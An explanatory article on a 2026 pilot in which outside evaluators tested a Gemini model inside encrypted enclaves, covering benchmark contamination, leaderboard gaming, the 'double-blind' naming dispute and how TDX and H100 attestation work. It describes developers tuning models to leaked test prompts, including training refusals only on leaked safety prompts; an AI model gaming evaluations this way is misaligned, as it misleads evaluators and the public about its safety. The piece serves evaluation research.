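# Google DeepMind's double-blind AI evaluation pilot: how the secure environment works and what must still be trusted

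## The problem of testing a closed model, and the August 2026 pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the lighter language models in its Gemini family, on secret questions. The partners had designed the setup so that Google could not read the questions and the testers could not copy the model. The model ran on Google Cloud inside an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The testers sent their questions into the same enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester saw the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers. The partners call this a double-blind evaluation,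 but they admit that the protection was incomplete because outsiders could not inspect some of the Google code running in the enclave.

Five organisations took part. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the model owner, the company that holds the model under test. The evaluators, the outside bodies that bring the tests and grade the answers, were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, formed AVERI to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI took its questions from MLCommons, which runs shared tests of AI systems. One of those tests, AILuminate, covers users "with malicious intent or intent to self-harm", according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Singapore's institute, which belongs to an international network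 of such institutes with members in nine countries and the European Union, brought its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017, wrote PySyft, the software each side used to submit its material and approve the other's.

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried the idea using PySyft and an enclave. They tested GPT-2, a model that anyone can download, on five rows of a biology dataset, and nothing in the trial was secret. The announcement of the August pilot, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), presents it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical account released with the announcement, describes the method and the two tests. Its thirty authors include staff from all five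 organisations, and half list Google as an affiliation, so most of what outsiders know about the pilot comes from people who took part in it.

### Prompts or weights

A language model in use consists of its weights and its inference code, the program that uses the weights to turn a prompt (the text a user sends) into an answer. Anyone who has both has a working copy of the model. Some companies publish their weights, so an evaluator can download the model and test it in private. The company behind a closed, or proprietary, model keeps the weights on its own machines and offers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send prompts over the internet and get answers back.

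A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. Its scores are informative only if the items are new to the model. Developers train a model first on a very large body of text, much of it from the web (pre-training), and then on a smaller amount of material that shapes how it responds (post-training). If test items or close variants of them get into either stage, which is called contamination, a good score may reflect memory more than ability.

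To test a closed model through the API, an evaluator has to send its prompts in plain text to the company whose model is being tested. Even if no model has processed those prompts before, their secrecy then depends on that company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the part its makers hold back completely. Besides the risk of contamination, prompts about cyberattacks or weapons may be dangerous in themselves, and an evaluator working for a government may not be free to show them to a company at all.

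The evaluator could instead ask for the weights and run the test on its own machines. Some testing programmes work this way. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its *AITE FAQ* that it protects the models participants submit to its AITE evaluation as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material. But the owner of a leading model who hands over the weights risks their theft. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief could also use the model without the owner's controls on misuse. Trask and colleagues say that evaluators sometimes get direct access to weights for high-stakes work, such as examining a model's internal activity, but that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the owner, for instance as employees. They know of no outside evaluator that has received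 a leading model's weights in readable form simply to keep a benchmark secret.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a "mutual privacy problem" and define it using two sets for each party. The private set is the information that a party wants to keep from the other, and the required set is the information that it needs from the other for the evaluation to go ahead. A privacy problem exists when one party's required set overlaps the other's private set, and it is mutual when this happens in both directions. Information here includes access to a model or a dataset, as well as assurances, such as knowing that the model under test is the one the public will get. The private sets can therefore include more than weights and prompts. An owner may also want to hide the model's architecture, its training methods and the details of its safeguards, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades.

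Model owners and evaluators have mostly relied on promises. The owner signs a contract or agrees not to log the prompts, and the evaluator uses the API. Isaac and colleagues write that such measures "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Trask and colleagues cite no case in which one failed, but they object that the evaluator has to take the promise on trust, and that a company that means to keep its word can still leak prompts by accident. This arrangement also hurts the owner, because a sceptic can always attribute a good score to leakage.

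FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems announced in November 2024, shows how informal a laboratory's promise not to train on a test can be. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. It has access to the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them, for which it was to receive only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the material was verbal, as Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged in remarks reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI also argued, reasonably, in a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that laboratories benefit from having uncontaminated tests. The agreement may well have held, but somebody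 comparing o3's score with a rival's had no way of checking.

### Tuning to a test on purpose

A benchmark score can be misleading because a company deliberately optimises for the test, or because test items accidentally end up in the training data. Keeping the test secret helps with both problems, though it helps less with deliberate optimisation than the pilot's own account suggests.

Trask and colleagues begin their case with companies that deliberately chose which of their scores to keep on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to that site type a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies enter many unreleased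 versions privately and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. According to press reports cited in *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on the leaderboard differed from the one it released. Several of Singh's co-authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and felt that the site had treated them unfairly. The count of private versions does not depend on their opinion of the site.

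Entering 27 versions helps a company because every measured score contains some luck. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with ordinary random error, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. The company needs only the scores to exploit this, so sealing the prompts in an enclave would not stop it. To address this, Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score and capping the number of private versions, for example at three.

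A second finding in the same paper applies more directly to the pilot. Companies whose models answer Arena prompts through their own APIs can collect those prompts, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They trained versions of a model on mixtures containing different shares of this data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This kind of tuning does require the prompts or very similar ones, so a company that never sees any cannot do it.

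### Leakage that nobody intended

For accidental contamination, Trask and colleagues rely on an older study, *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It examined 31 models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Each set has a training split, which developers may use to teach a model, and a test split for grading it. The researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase the problems, then measured how much better each model predicted the original wording than the paraphrase. If this gap is much larger on the training split than on the test split, the model was probably trained on the training split.

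Trask and colleagues overstate the result when they report "strong evidence of benchmark data leakage" for roughly half of the 31 models. Xu and colleagues write that about half of the models "may have" drawn on the benchmarks' training data, which they count as leakage because their definition covers both the training and test splits. But studying the training split doesn't in itself expose a model to the test questions, and Xu and colleagues consider it acceptable to use benchmark data to improve a model if the developer documents it. They raise the possibility that test data leaked into many models, but they give few firm examples. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every passage they sampled from 25 problems in the MATH test split, and Aquila2-34B was already known to have accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test split. The method can also miss leaks, because a model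 that has seen both splits equally shows no difference between them. The paper therefore doesn't establish how many of the 31 models had seen test items, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

Better evidence about recent models comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, each with a known fix. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over as many as 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The Gemini model could do this when given only a task's identification number. This is clear evidence of contamination, but the material had been on the open web for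 years. Keeping a benchmark unpublished prevents contamination from the open web without the need for an enclave.

The route that matters for the pilot is narrower. Private prompts can leak when someone uses them to test a model. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much benchmark material had reached OpenAI this way. They reviewed 212 papers that had tested OpenAI's models in the year after ChatGPT's release. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. These papers had passed on about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI could have trained on these items, but the study could not determine whether it did. Balloccu and colleagues left out papers that used only the API, trusting OpenAI's policy of not training on API traffic. Xu and colleagues, however, cautioned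 that a provider might train on benchmark items it received through an API.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a leaked test set changes a model's score. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (individual weights), and mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set and its solutions into the training text. Models trained on up to about 10 copies scored hardly better than models trained on none, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gain came entirely from memorisation, because it disappeared for every model size and number of copies when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

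Trask and colleagues accurately cite this study for the claim that inflation grows with the amount of contamination and with model size, but they don't mention how much contamination it used. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and the largest model trained on roughly 7 billion, so a hundred copies made up about 2% of its training data. A few thousand prompts that appeared once in a commercial model's pre-training data would be a far smaller share. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text diluted the effect, and that larger models lost their advantage sooner. But even a single copy of the test set made almost all the models better at predicting its solutions than any amount of clean training would have, by the researchers' extrapolation, although the models' scores barely changed.

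None of these studies tested a model trained to refuse leaked safety prompts, so we can't tell from them how much damage such a leak would do. Prompts that reach a company through testing are more likely to end up in post-training, where a small amount of material has a much larger effect. Balloccu and colleagues argue that a prompt with its instructions is useful training material even without an answer attached. A missing answer makes a mathematics problem harder to train on, but it hardly matters for a request for help in building a weapon, since the response the evaluator hopes for is nearly always a refusal. A company could, on purpose or by accident, train a model to refuse a few hundred leaked requests of that kind and leave it as willing as before to answer others like them.

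## What "double-blind" means here

In the pilot, a double-blind evaluation is a test in which the model owner does not see the prompts and the evaluator does not see the weights. Isaac and colleagues define it only this way, but the other partners include more. OpenMined says that Google also could not see the model's answers. Trask and colleagues also let the owner hide its inference code and the evaluator hide its grading method.

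The answers belong in the definition because a model's answer usually repeats the subject of the question and often some of its wording. An owner who could read several hundred answers could reconstruct much of the test without seeing the prompts. The inference code also belongs there because it can reveal trade secrets even to someone who never gets the weights.

"Not see" here means "not be able to read", since Google's own hardware processed the prompts. The definition covers only these materials. Each party may know who the other is, and AVERI knew throughout the pilot that it was testing a Google model. In drug trials and peer review, where the term was already familiar, "double-blind" normally means that this sort of information is hidden.

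### Drug trials and peer review

In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or a comparison, often a dummy pill called a placebo. People usually call the trial double-blind if neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide for researchers planning trials, defines blinding as keeping "the study group assignment hidden after allocation".

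Trials conceal who received which treatment because knowing this changes how people behave and what they report. Patients may feel better because they believe they are taking the real drug, which is the placebo effect. A doctor who knows may adjust a dose or withdraw a patient, and a researcher scoring something subjective, such as quality of life, may see the improvement they expected. This last problem applies most directly to AI testing, where somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review of 52 trials published in 2023 and 2024, cites earlier findings that treatments look more effective when the people measuring the outcome know who received them. Researchers in 44 of the 52 trials reported that these assessors did not know.

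In double-blind peer review, a paper's author and its referee do not know each other's names, but the referee reads the whole paper. CoARA's *Double blind peer-review* (2026) describes the same arrangement for applicants and reviewers, and says the main aim is to avoid bias caused by an applicant's personal characteristics. It also warns that a reviewer may be able to work out who the applicant is.

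Double-blind trials and peer review hide facts that might sway someone's judgement. In the pilot, each side hid things that the other might copy or misuse. Hiding the prompts also protects the score, because it stops Google from preparing the model for them. Hiding the weights protects only Google's property, since an evaluator who had copied all of Gemini's weights could still have graded its answers fairly.

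A closer medical equivalent to keeping the prompts secret is allocation concealment, which means hiding the random list that determines the next patient's group. If doctors could read the list, they could steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favoured. *Who knew?* (Lang and Stroup, 2020) distinguishes concealment, which prevents this kind of rigging before a trial starts, from blinding, which prevents people from distorting the trial afterwards. In these terms, the pilot concealed the test from the party that could have rigged it, but it did not blind the graders.

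### Who could see what

Medical researchers have never agreed on what "double-blind" means either. Lang and Stroup cite a study in which 91 physicians named 17 different combinations of people who would be blinded, and 25 textbooks gave nine. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes a survey by other researchers in which trial authors gave 15 working definitions, and most thought their own was the usual one. In 2010, CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, advised researchers to abandon the term, but many kept using it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 622 anaesthesiology trials in which "double blind" was still the most common description, while only 14% of the reports made clear whether the participants, the healthcare providers and the data collectors were each blinded.

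Lang and Stroup would drop the word "double" and have every blinded trial include a "Who Knew" table, which lists each group of people, what the researchers withheld from them and how, and whether the secrecy held. The table below applies this idea to the pilot. It shows the access that the partners report, with "not stated" where the published accounts leave a point open. Outsiders could not inspect some of Google's code in the enclave, so each "no" in Google's column depends partly on trust.

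| | Google DeepMind | AVERI | Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No | Yes, for its own test | Yes, for its own test |
| Model answers | No | Yes, for its own test | Not stated |
| Weights | Yes | No | No |
| Inference code | Yes | Not all of it; how much is not stated | Not stated |
| Grading code | Not stated | Yes, if it used any | Not stated |
| Model's identity | Yes | Yes | Yes; when it learned this is not stated |
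| Hazard categories | Yes for AILuminate; not stated for Singapore's test beyond its general subject | Yes, for its own test | Yes, for its own test |
| Final report | Yes, from AVERI; not stated for Singapore's test | Yes, as its author | Not stated |

It is unclear whether Google could have seen any grading code, because the pilot seems to have departed from the general design. In Trask and colleagues' design, the enclave scores the answers and sends the evaluator only aggregate figures, so even the evaluator would not read the answers. In the test they report, AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff evaluated them, so there may have been no grading code for Google to see. They do not describe how the Singapore institute graded its test. OpenMined writes of "AVERI and Singapore AISI's prompts and responses", which suggests that the institute received its answers too.

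MLCommons had obtained AVERI's prompts from outside data providers under non-disclosure terms and did not share them widely even within its own working groups. The pilot could keep the prompts from Google, but their secrecy still depended on everyone who had written or handled them beforehand.

### Biderman's objection and Trask's answer

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, objected to the name on August 27, 2026, the day of the announcement. She has studied leaked tests herself, as a co-author of the contamination study by Schaeffer and colleagues that the pilot's technical report cites. She said the setup addresses neither placebo effects nor researcher bias, the two problems that double-blind experiments exist to solve. She added that an evaluator who did not know whose model it was grading would be less open to favouritism. Andrew Trask of OpenMined, the technical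 report's first author, replied that the laboratory had not seen the prompts or answers and the evaluators had not seen the model's weights.

Biderman's point about placebo effects is correct, but it is a weak criticism of the pilot. The pilot gave no treatment and had no comparison group, so there was no placebo effect to control. The partners borrowed the term "double-blind" from a different kind of experiment, but that doesn't make the test defective.

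Researcher bias is more serious. AVERI's staff had to judge the answers, they knew the model was Google's, and some of their colleagues wrote the technical report with Google's employees. Money may also bias them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Miles Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work, and its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. But it accepts API credits (free use of models) from six companies, including Google DeepMind.

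An evaluator can also lean towards a company without receiving anything from it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who worries that the company will never hire him or invite him back unless his findings are glowing. He argues that AEF-1, a set of independence rules for outside evaluators, cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing present results. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises a similar concern about private firms that build and run tests, and warns that they can be biased even when they act in good faith. These concerns are a reason to want graders who do not know whose answers they are reading, which the enclave does not provide, but they are not evidence that AVERI favoured Google.

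Trask's reply describes the design accurately, and he could fairly add that medicine has no settled definition of "double-blind" for him to violate. His kind of secrecy also keeps the questions from the company that made the model. Biderman's would not, because it hides the model's name from the person rating it instead. Chatbot Arena already blinds its graders this way, yet companies could still get hold of its prompts. VentureBeat reports that HUMAINE, a comparison of models run by the data company Prolific, also uses blind testing, with a representative sample of people.

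Still, Trask's reply does not address favouritism, and Biderman has the better case on the choice of name. Medical definitions disagree about who must be blind, but the hidden information is nearly always which group a patient is in, or something else that might bias a judgement. Someone who knows the term from medicine could easily assume that AVERI's graders did not know whose model they were grading. The word also brings prestige. Lang and Stroup observe that many people take the mere use of "blinding" as a sign of a good study, which is one reason they doubted that researchers would give up the term.

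"Mutual secrecy", a phrase Trask and colleagues themselves use, would avoid the false suggestion of an unbiased grader. OpenMined's "mutual confidentiality" and Bucknall and colleagues' "mutual privacy" mean much the same. All three phrases make it clear that two parties are keeping things from each other, but not what those things are. "Mutual secrecy" could suggest that the parties hid their identities or meant to hide the results from the public. It also doesn't distinguish hiding the prompts from hiding the weights, so it loses the connection with a trustworthy score that "blind" at least hints at. It is the more accurate label if it comes with a list of what was hidden and from whom.

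### Hard cases

A test can be double-blind in the pilot's sense even if the evaluator knows the model's name, as AVERI did, though not under a definition that requires graders not to know which model they are grading. The partners could not easily have hidden the name from AVERI as an organisation, because an evaluator needs to know what it has tested.

The individual graders do not need to know which model produced the answers. In drug trials, the SPIRIT guide notes, researchers can often blind the people who assess outcomes even when the treatments differ too obviously to blind patients and their carers. Similarly, one group at AVERI could deal with Google and run the enclave, then give colleagues an unlabelled, shuffled set of answers from Gemini and several other models. This would require the other models' answers, and an experienced grader might still recognise a model's style. Grading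 could instead be automated. AILuminate's standard system uses a tuned ensemble of safety evaluation models, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The evaluator could also settle its grading rules before seeing any answers. This resembles what PsyPost describes as "blind analysis", in which researchers see no results until they have checked their methods. All three approaches are compatible with an enclave.

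An owner that knows the hazard categories but not the prompts also satisfies the definition. Isaac and colleagues compare contamination to a student peeking at the exam questions; knowing the categories is more like knowing the syllabus. Google almost certainly knew AILuminate's categories, because MLCommons publishes them along with the criteria for judging responses and 12,000 practice prompts per language. MLCommons keeps another 12,000 prompts private for the official test. If a company uses the public material to make its model refuse dangerous requests in general, the model is safer and a higher score is deserved.

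If the secret prompts closely resemble the practice ones, an owner could train on near-copies of the test without ever seeing it, and encryption would not prevent this. AVERI drew its prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed, so those exact prompts could not have been exposed through earlier testing. However, Trask and colleagues give no measure of how different the secret prompts were from the published ones. A stricter definition would require the owner to have seen neither the prompts nor close variants of them.

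The definition fits least well when the owner later receives a report on the model's failures, as Google did from AVERI. How much the owner learns about the prompts depends on what the report contains. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and the owner learns only how many the model failed. There are 1,001 possible results, so the number carries at most log₂(1,001), or about 10, bits of information, roughly enough to specify a word or two of English. The owner learns almost nothing about the prompts from one such number, but it learns more if it can submit many versions of the model and get a score for each.

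A written description can reveal far more than a score. If the evaluator reports that the model failed some questions about explosives, the owner learns where to look. If it reports that the model gives working instructions when the request is framed as a safety lesson, the owner learns what to train against. If it quotes a prompt, that prompt is no longer secret. The test would still have been double-blind when it ran, since the owner could not have used a later report to prepare for it. But an evaluator that wants the owner to fix dangerous behaviour has to describe that behaviour, and the more precise the description, the less the evaluator can learn by reusing the same prompts on the next version of the model.

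## How an enclave hides data and proves what it is running

A company that rents a computer from a cloud provider normally has to trust the provider with everything on it. It usually rents a virtual machine, a computer defined in software that shares physical hardware with others. A program called the hypervisor creates these machines and divides memory and processor time between them, and whoever controls the hypervisor can read or change any machine's memory. Trask and colleagues name two ways a dishonest operator could use this power. It could read the customer's data, or pretend to run the customer's program while running a different one and returning false results. They call protection against the first "privacy" and against the second "veracity".

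The evaluators in the pilot needed both privacy and veracity because Google ran the hardware and owned the model under test. Google could have read the prompts out of memory if the enclave had lacked privacy, and without veracity it could have swapped in a program that answered the prompts correctly but kept a copy of them.

An enclave provides both guarantees by moving trust from the operator to the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues conclude that the operator and the manufacturer would have to collude to break them. This is accurate for the intended design, but it assumes the chip has no flaws that the operator could exploit alone, and researchers have found such flaws. The guarantees also don't cover availability, since the operator can switch the machine off at any time.

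### Encrypted memory in the processor

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip when making it. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a signed certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Engineers call the secret numbers and the certificate the root of trust, because every later check relies on them. Someone who extracted the secret numbers could use an ordinary computer to sign any message as if they were the chip.

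The chip encrypts memory with a different key. The pilot's processor used Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which can turn a whole virtual machine into an enclave. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works, based on Intel's public documents and source code. When the hypervisor requests a new enclave, an Intel-signed program called the TDX module has the processor generate a random key for that enclave alone. The key stays inside the encryption hardware, where no software can read it, and lasts only as long as the enclave does.

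Data is unencrypted inside the processor because the processor has to compute with it. When data leaves for main memory, the hardware encrypts it in 64-byte blocks with AES, a standard cipher, and decrypts each block on the way back. A technician who removed the memory modules and read them would find only ciphertext.

Other software on the same machine cannot read even the ciphertext. The hardware marks each block that belongs to an enclave with an ownership bit, and if the hypervisor tries to read a marked block, it gets zeros. If it got ciphertext instead, it could watch for changes and learn when the enclave had written to a particular place. The hypervisor can still overwrite a block, but doing so clears the ownership bit. The next time the enclave reads that block, the processor flags it as poisoned and the TDX module shuts the enclave down permanently. Somebody with direct physical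 access to the memory could change the block and the bit together, so TDX also has an optional stronger mode that stores a short authentication code with each block, which an attacker cannot compute without the secret key.

Disks and networks lie outside this boundary. TDX does not protect data that an enclave places in memory it shares with other devices, so the software inside has to encrypt the data first. It encrypts disk data with keys that exist only in the protected memory, and it can encrypt network traffic with TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

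### Getting data to and from the graphics chip

Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. The pilot used one NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Weights and prompts must travel from the processor to the GPU over a connection called PCIe, which the operator could tap.

NVIDIA has published little about how the H100's confidential mode works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between the GPU and its driver (the program that controls it). Their test machine had the same model of GPU but an AMD processor instead of an Intel one. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it and the driver inside the enclave agree on a shared secret. From this they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic and, in most cases, for each direction. The paper lists 44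 keys in total.

A prompt to the model passes through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the enclave, the GPU and the operator can all reach. The software in the enclave encrypts the prompt before putting it there. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The answer returns the same way. Both sides also advance a counter with every message, so if an attacker recorded an old message and sent it again, the message would fail the check.

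The weights and prompts are unencrypted inside the GPU's protected region. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, although its successor, the B100, does. The H100's memory holds the weights while the model is answering, so Trask and colleagues' statement that the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in RAM is true only of the CPU's memory.

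The H100 relies on a firewall instead, which blocks the rest of the machine from reading the protected region and most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register blocking by trying to read every address in a 16-megabyte window of registers. With confidential mode off, about 8% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned something. NVIDIA does not document what most of the registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones were harmless and asked the company to explain them. NVIDIA's design is not meant to defend against an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes the memory inside, though Gu and colleagues think this would be hard and would probably ruin the chip.

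They also found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the accompanying bookkeeping readable, so an operator could follow the progress of commands and might be able to reorder or repeat some of them. The time that larger transfers take also reveals something about their size. These leaks expose the pattern of activity, but not the text of a prompt or the values of the weights. Much of NVIDIA's software is closed, and the researchers could not determine how well it protects the path that ordinary GPU programs use.

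The H100 also limits how large a model can be. H100s exchange data over a separate link that confidential mode leaves unencrypted, and Google's service supports only one GPU per enclave. A model too big for one H100 would need different hardware. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the link between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

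### How a machine records what it loads

Encryption prevents the operator from reading data inside the enclave, but it doesn't verify which program is running there. Even if the encryption works perfectly, that program could send every prompt to Google. The user therefore needs evidence about the software before sending anything.

The evidence consists of hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. TDX uses SHA-384, whose output is 384 bits long.

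A computer starts in layers. Its firmware starts a bootloader, which starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), which starts everything else. In a measured boot, each layer hashes the next one and records the result before handing over control. The bootloader therefore records the kernel's hash before a malicious kernel could run and misreport it. No earlier layer exists to measure the firmware, so the TDX module measures it while the hypervisor loads it.

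The measurements go into special registers that the TDX module maintains. If software could simply write a value to a register, the malicious kernel could replace its own hash with that of a genuine kernel. Instead, software can only extend a register, using this rule:

new value = hash(old value joined to hash of component)

The registers that record software during startup begin at zero. In a toy version of the rule, the "hash function" divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder, and the genuine firmware, kernel and container (a packaged application) have hashes of 41, 17 and 62. An attacker changes one file in the kernel, which changes the kernel's hash to 85.

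| Component loaded | Genuine machine | Machine with altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 00 joined to 41 is 0041, remainder 41 | 00 joined to 41 is 0041, remainder 41 |
| Kernel | 41 joined to 17 is 4117, remainder 43 | 41 joined to 85 is 4185, remainder 14 |
| Container | 43 joined to 62 is 4362, remainder 94 | 14 joined to 62 is 1462, remainder 07 |

The container is identical on both machines, but the final values are 94 and 07, because each value depends on everything loaded before it.

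The toy function is too weak for real use. An attacker could load an extra file with a hash of 01 right after the altered kernel. Joining 14 to 01 gives 1401, whose remainder is 43, the same value the register would hold on the genuine machine. Loading the container then gives 94, as it would on the genuine machine. With SHA-384, finding a file that does this would take something like 2³⁸⁴ guesses, far more than any computer could make.

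A real TDX enclave has five registers. On Google's machines, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the first records the firmware, the second its configuration, the third the bootloader, and the fourth the kernel and its startup options. The fifth is free for other software to use. Since a register holds only one combined value, the machine also logs every component it measures. A verifier can apply the same rule to the logged hashes and check whether the result matches the register. If it does, the log is accurate, and the verifier can then examine each entry.

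### Checking the signed report

Attestation turns these registers into something a distant user can check. The user sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that they have never used before. The enclave passes it to the TDX module, which produces a report containing the nonce, the register values and the version of the protective software. A separate Intel-signed program on the same machine, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report came from this processor and signs it. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the result compactly as

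σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

where σ is the attestation and only the genuine hardware has the key needed to sign it.

The user then checks the signature by following a chain of certificates. Intel certifies a key belonging to the machine, that key certifies the quoting enclave's key, and the quoting enclave's key signed the report. The user also has to check that Intel has not revoked any of these certificates and that the protective software is up to date, because an old version may have known security flaws.

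The nonce must match the one the user sent. Without this check, an operator could save a valid report from a machine running the approved software, then load different software and present the old report. The register values must also match those the user expects for the approved software.

These checks could all pass even if the user were connected to the wrong machine. An operator could set up an ordinary computer that forwards the user's request to a real enclave and passes back the enclave's report. Every signature and hash would be correct, and the user would then send the secret prompts to the ordinary computer. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its report. The user encrypts the connection to that key. The ordinary computer can copy the report, but it can't complete the connection without the private key.

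The GPU needs its own attestation. The H100 signs a report containing 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. As Gu and colleagues describe, a program in the enclave verifies NVIDIA's certificate chain, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with a list of allowed values that NVIDIA publishes. The H100 derives its signing key from the secret in the chip and the measurements of some of its firmware, so changing that firmware would change the key. An enclave with a GPU therefore depends on two manufacturers, Intel and NVIDIA, and a serious failure by either could expose the data.

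### Why outsiders must be able to rebuild the software

A matching hash shows that the machine loaded the expected software, but the user also needs to know where the expected hash came from. If the operator supplied both the software and the hash, the two would always match, even if the software copied every prompt. The user needs to trace the hash to source code that an independent reviewer can read.

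Publishing the source code is not enough for this, because building the same code into a runnable program twice often gives slightly different results. The build tools may insert the date or a folder name, for instance, and any difference changes the hash completely. A reproducible build removes this variation, so anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical program, down to the last bit. A user can then read the code, build it, and calculate the hash the enclave should report.

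Most users will not rebuild the software themselves, and Trask and colleagues point out that they don't all have to. Honest rebuilders will all get the same hash, so a single one who gets a different hash and publishes it can expose a substitution. This is an advantage over trusting one auditor's word. But rebuilding only confirms which source code the machine is running, and someone still has to judge whether that code is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs an SSH server, which lets administrators log in remotely. Even if the enclave's software matched the published source exactly, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the code.

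An enclave's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that could break its guarantees if it were faulty or malicious. In the pilot's kind of enclave, this includes the Intel processor and the TDX module, the H100 and its firmware, and everything that runs inside the enclave, from the kernel to the application. The hypervisor and the cloud provider's staff are supposed to be outside it. A smaller base means less code to review and fewer places for attackers to look for mistakes.

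Nobody outside the manufacturers can rebuild all of this code, because the processor's lowest-level code is closed. Intel publishes the source of the TDX module, but as Cheng and colleagues note, users have to trust that the version Intel signed matches the source they reviewed. Trask and colleagues reply that this layer is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to target one victim. They are right about the operator, but a flaw or deliberate backdoor in Intel's code would affect every customer at once. In the pilot, outsiders also could not reproduce Google's builds of the guest operating system or inspect all of the code that ran Gemini.

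### How Confidential Space puts the parts together

The pilot got these mechanisms from Confidential Space, an existing Google Cloud service for running one approved program on private data from several parties. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* separates three roles: the data owners, the author of the program, and the operator who runs it. The service is meant to work even if none of them trusts the others. The operator can have full administrative control of the cloud account and still be unable to see the data.

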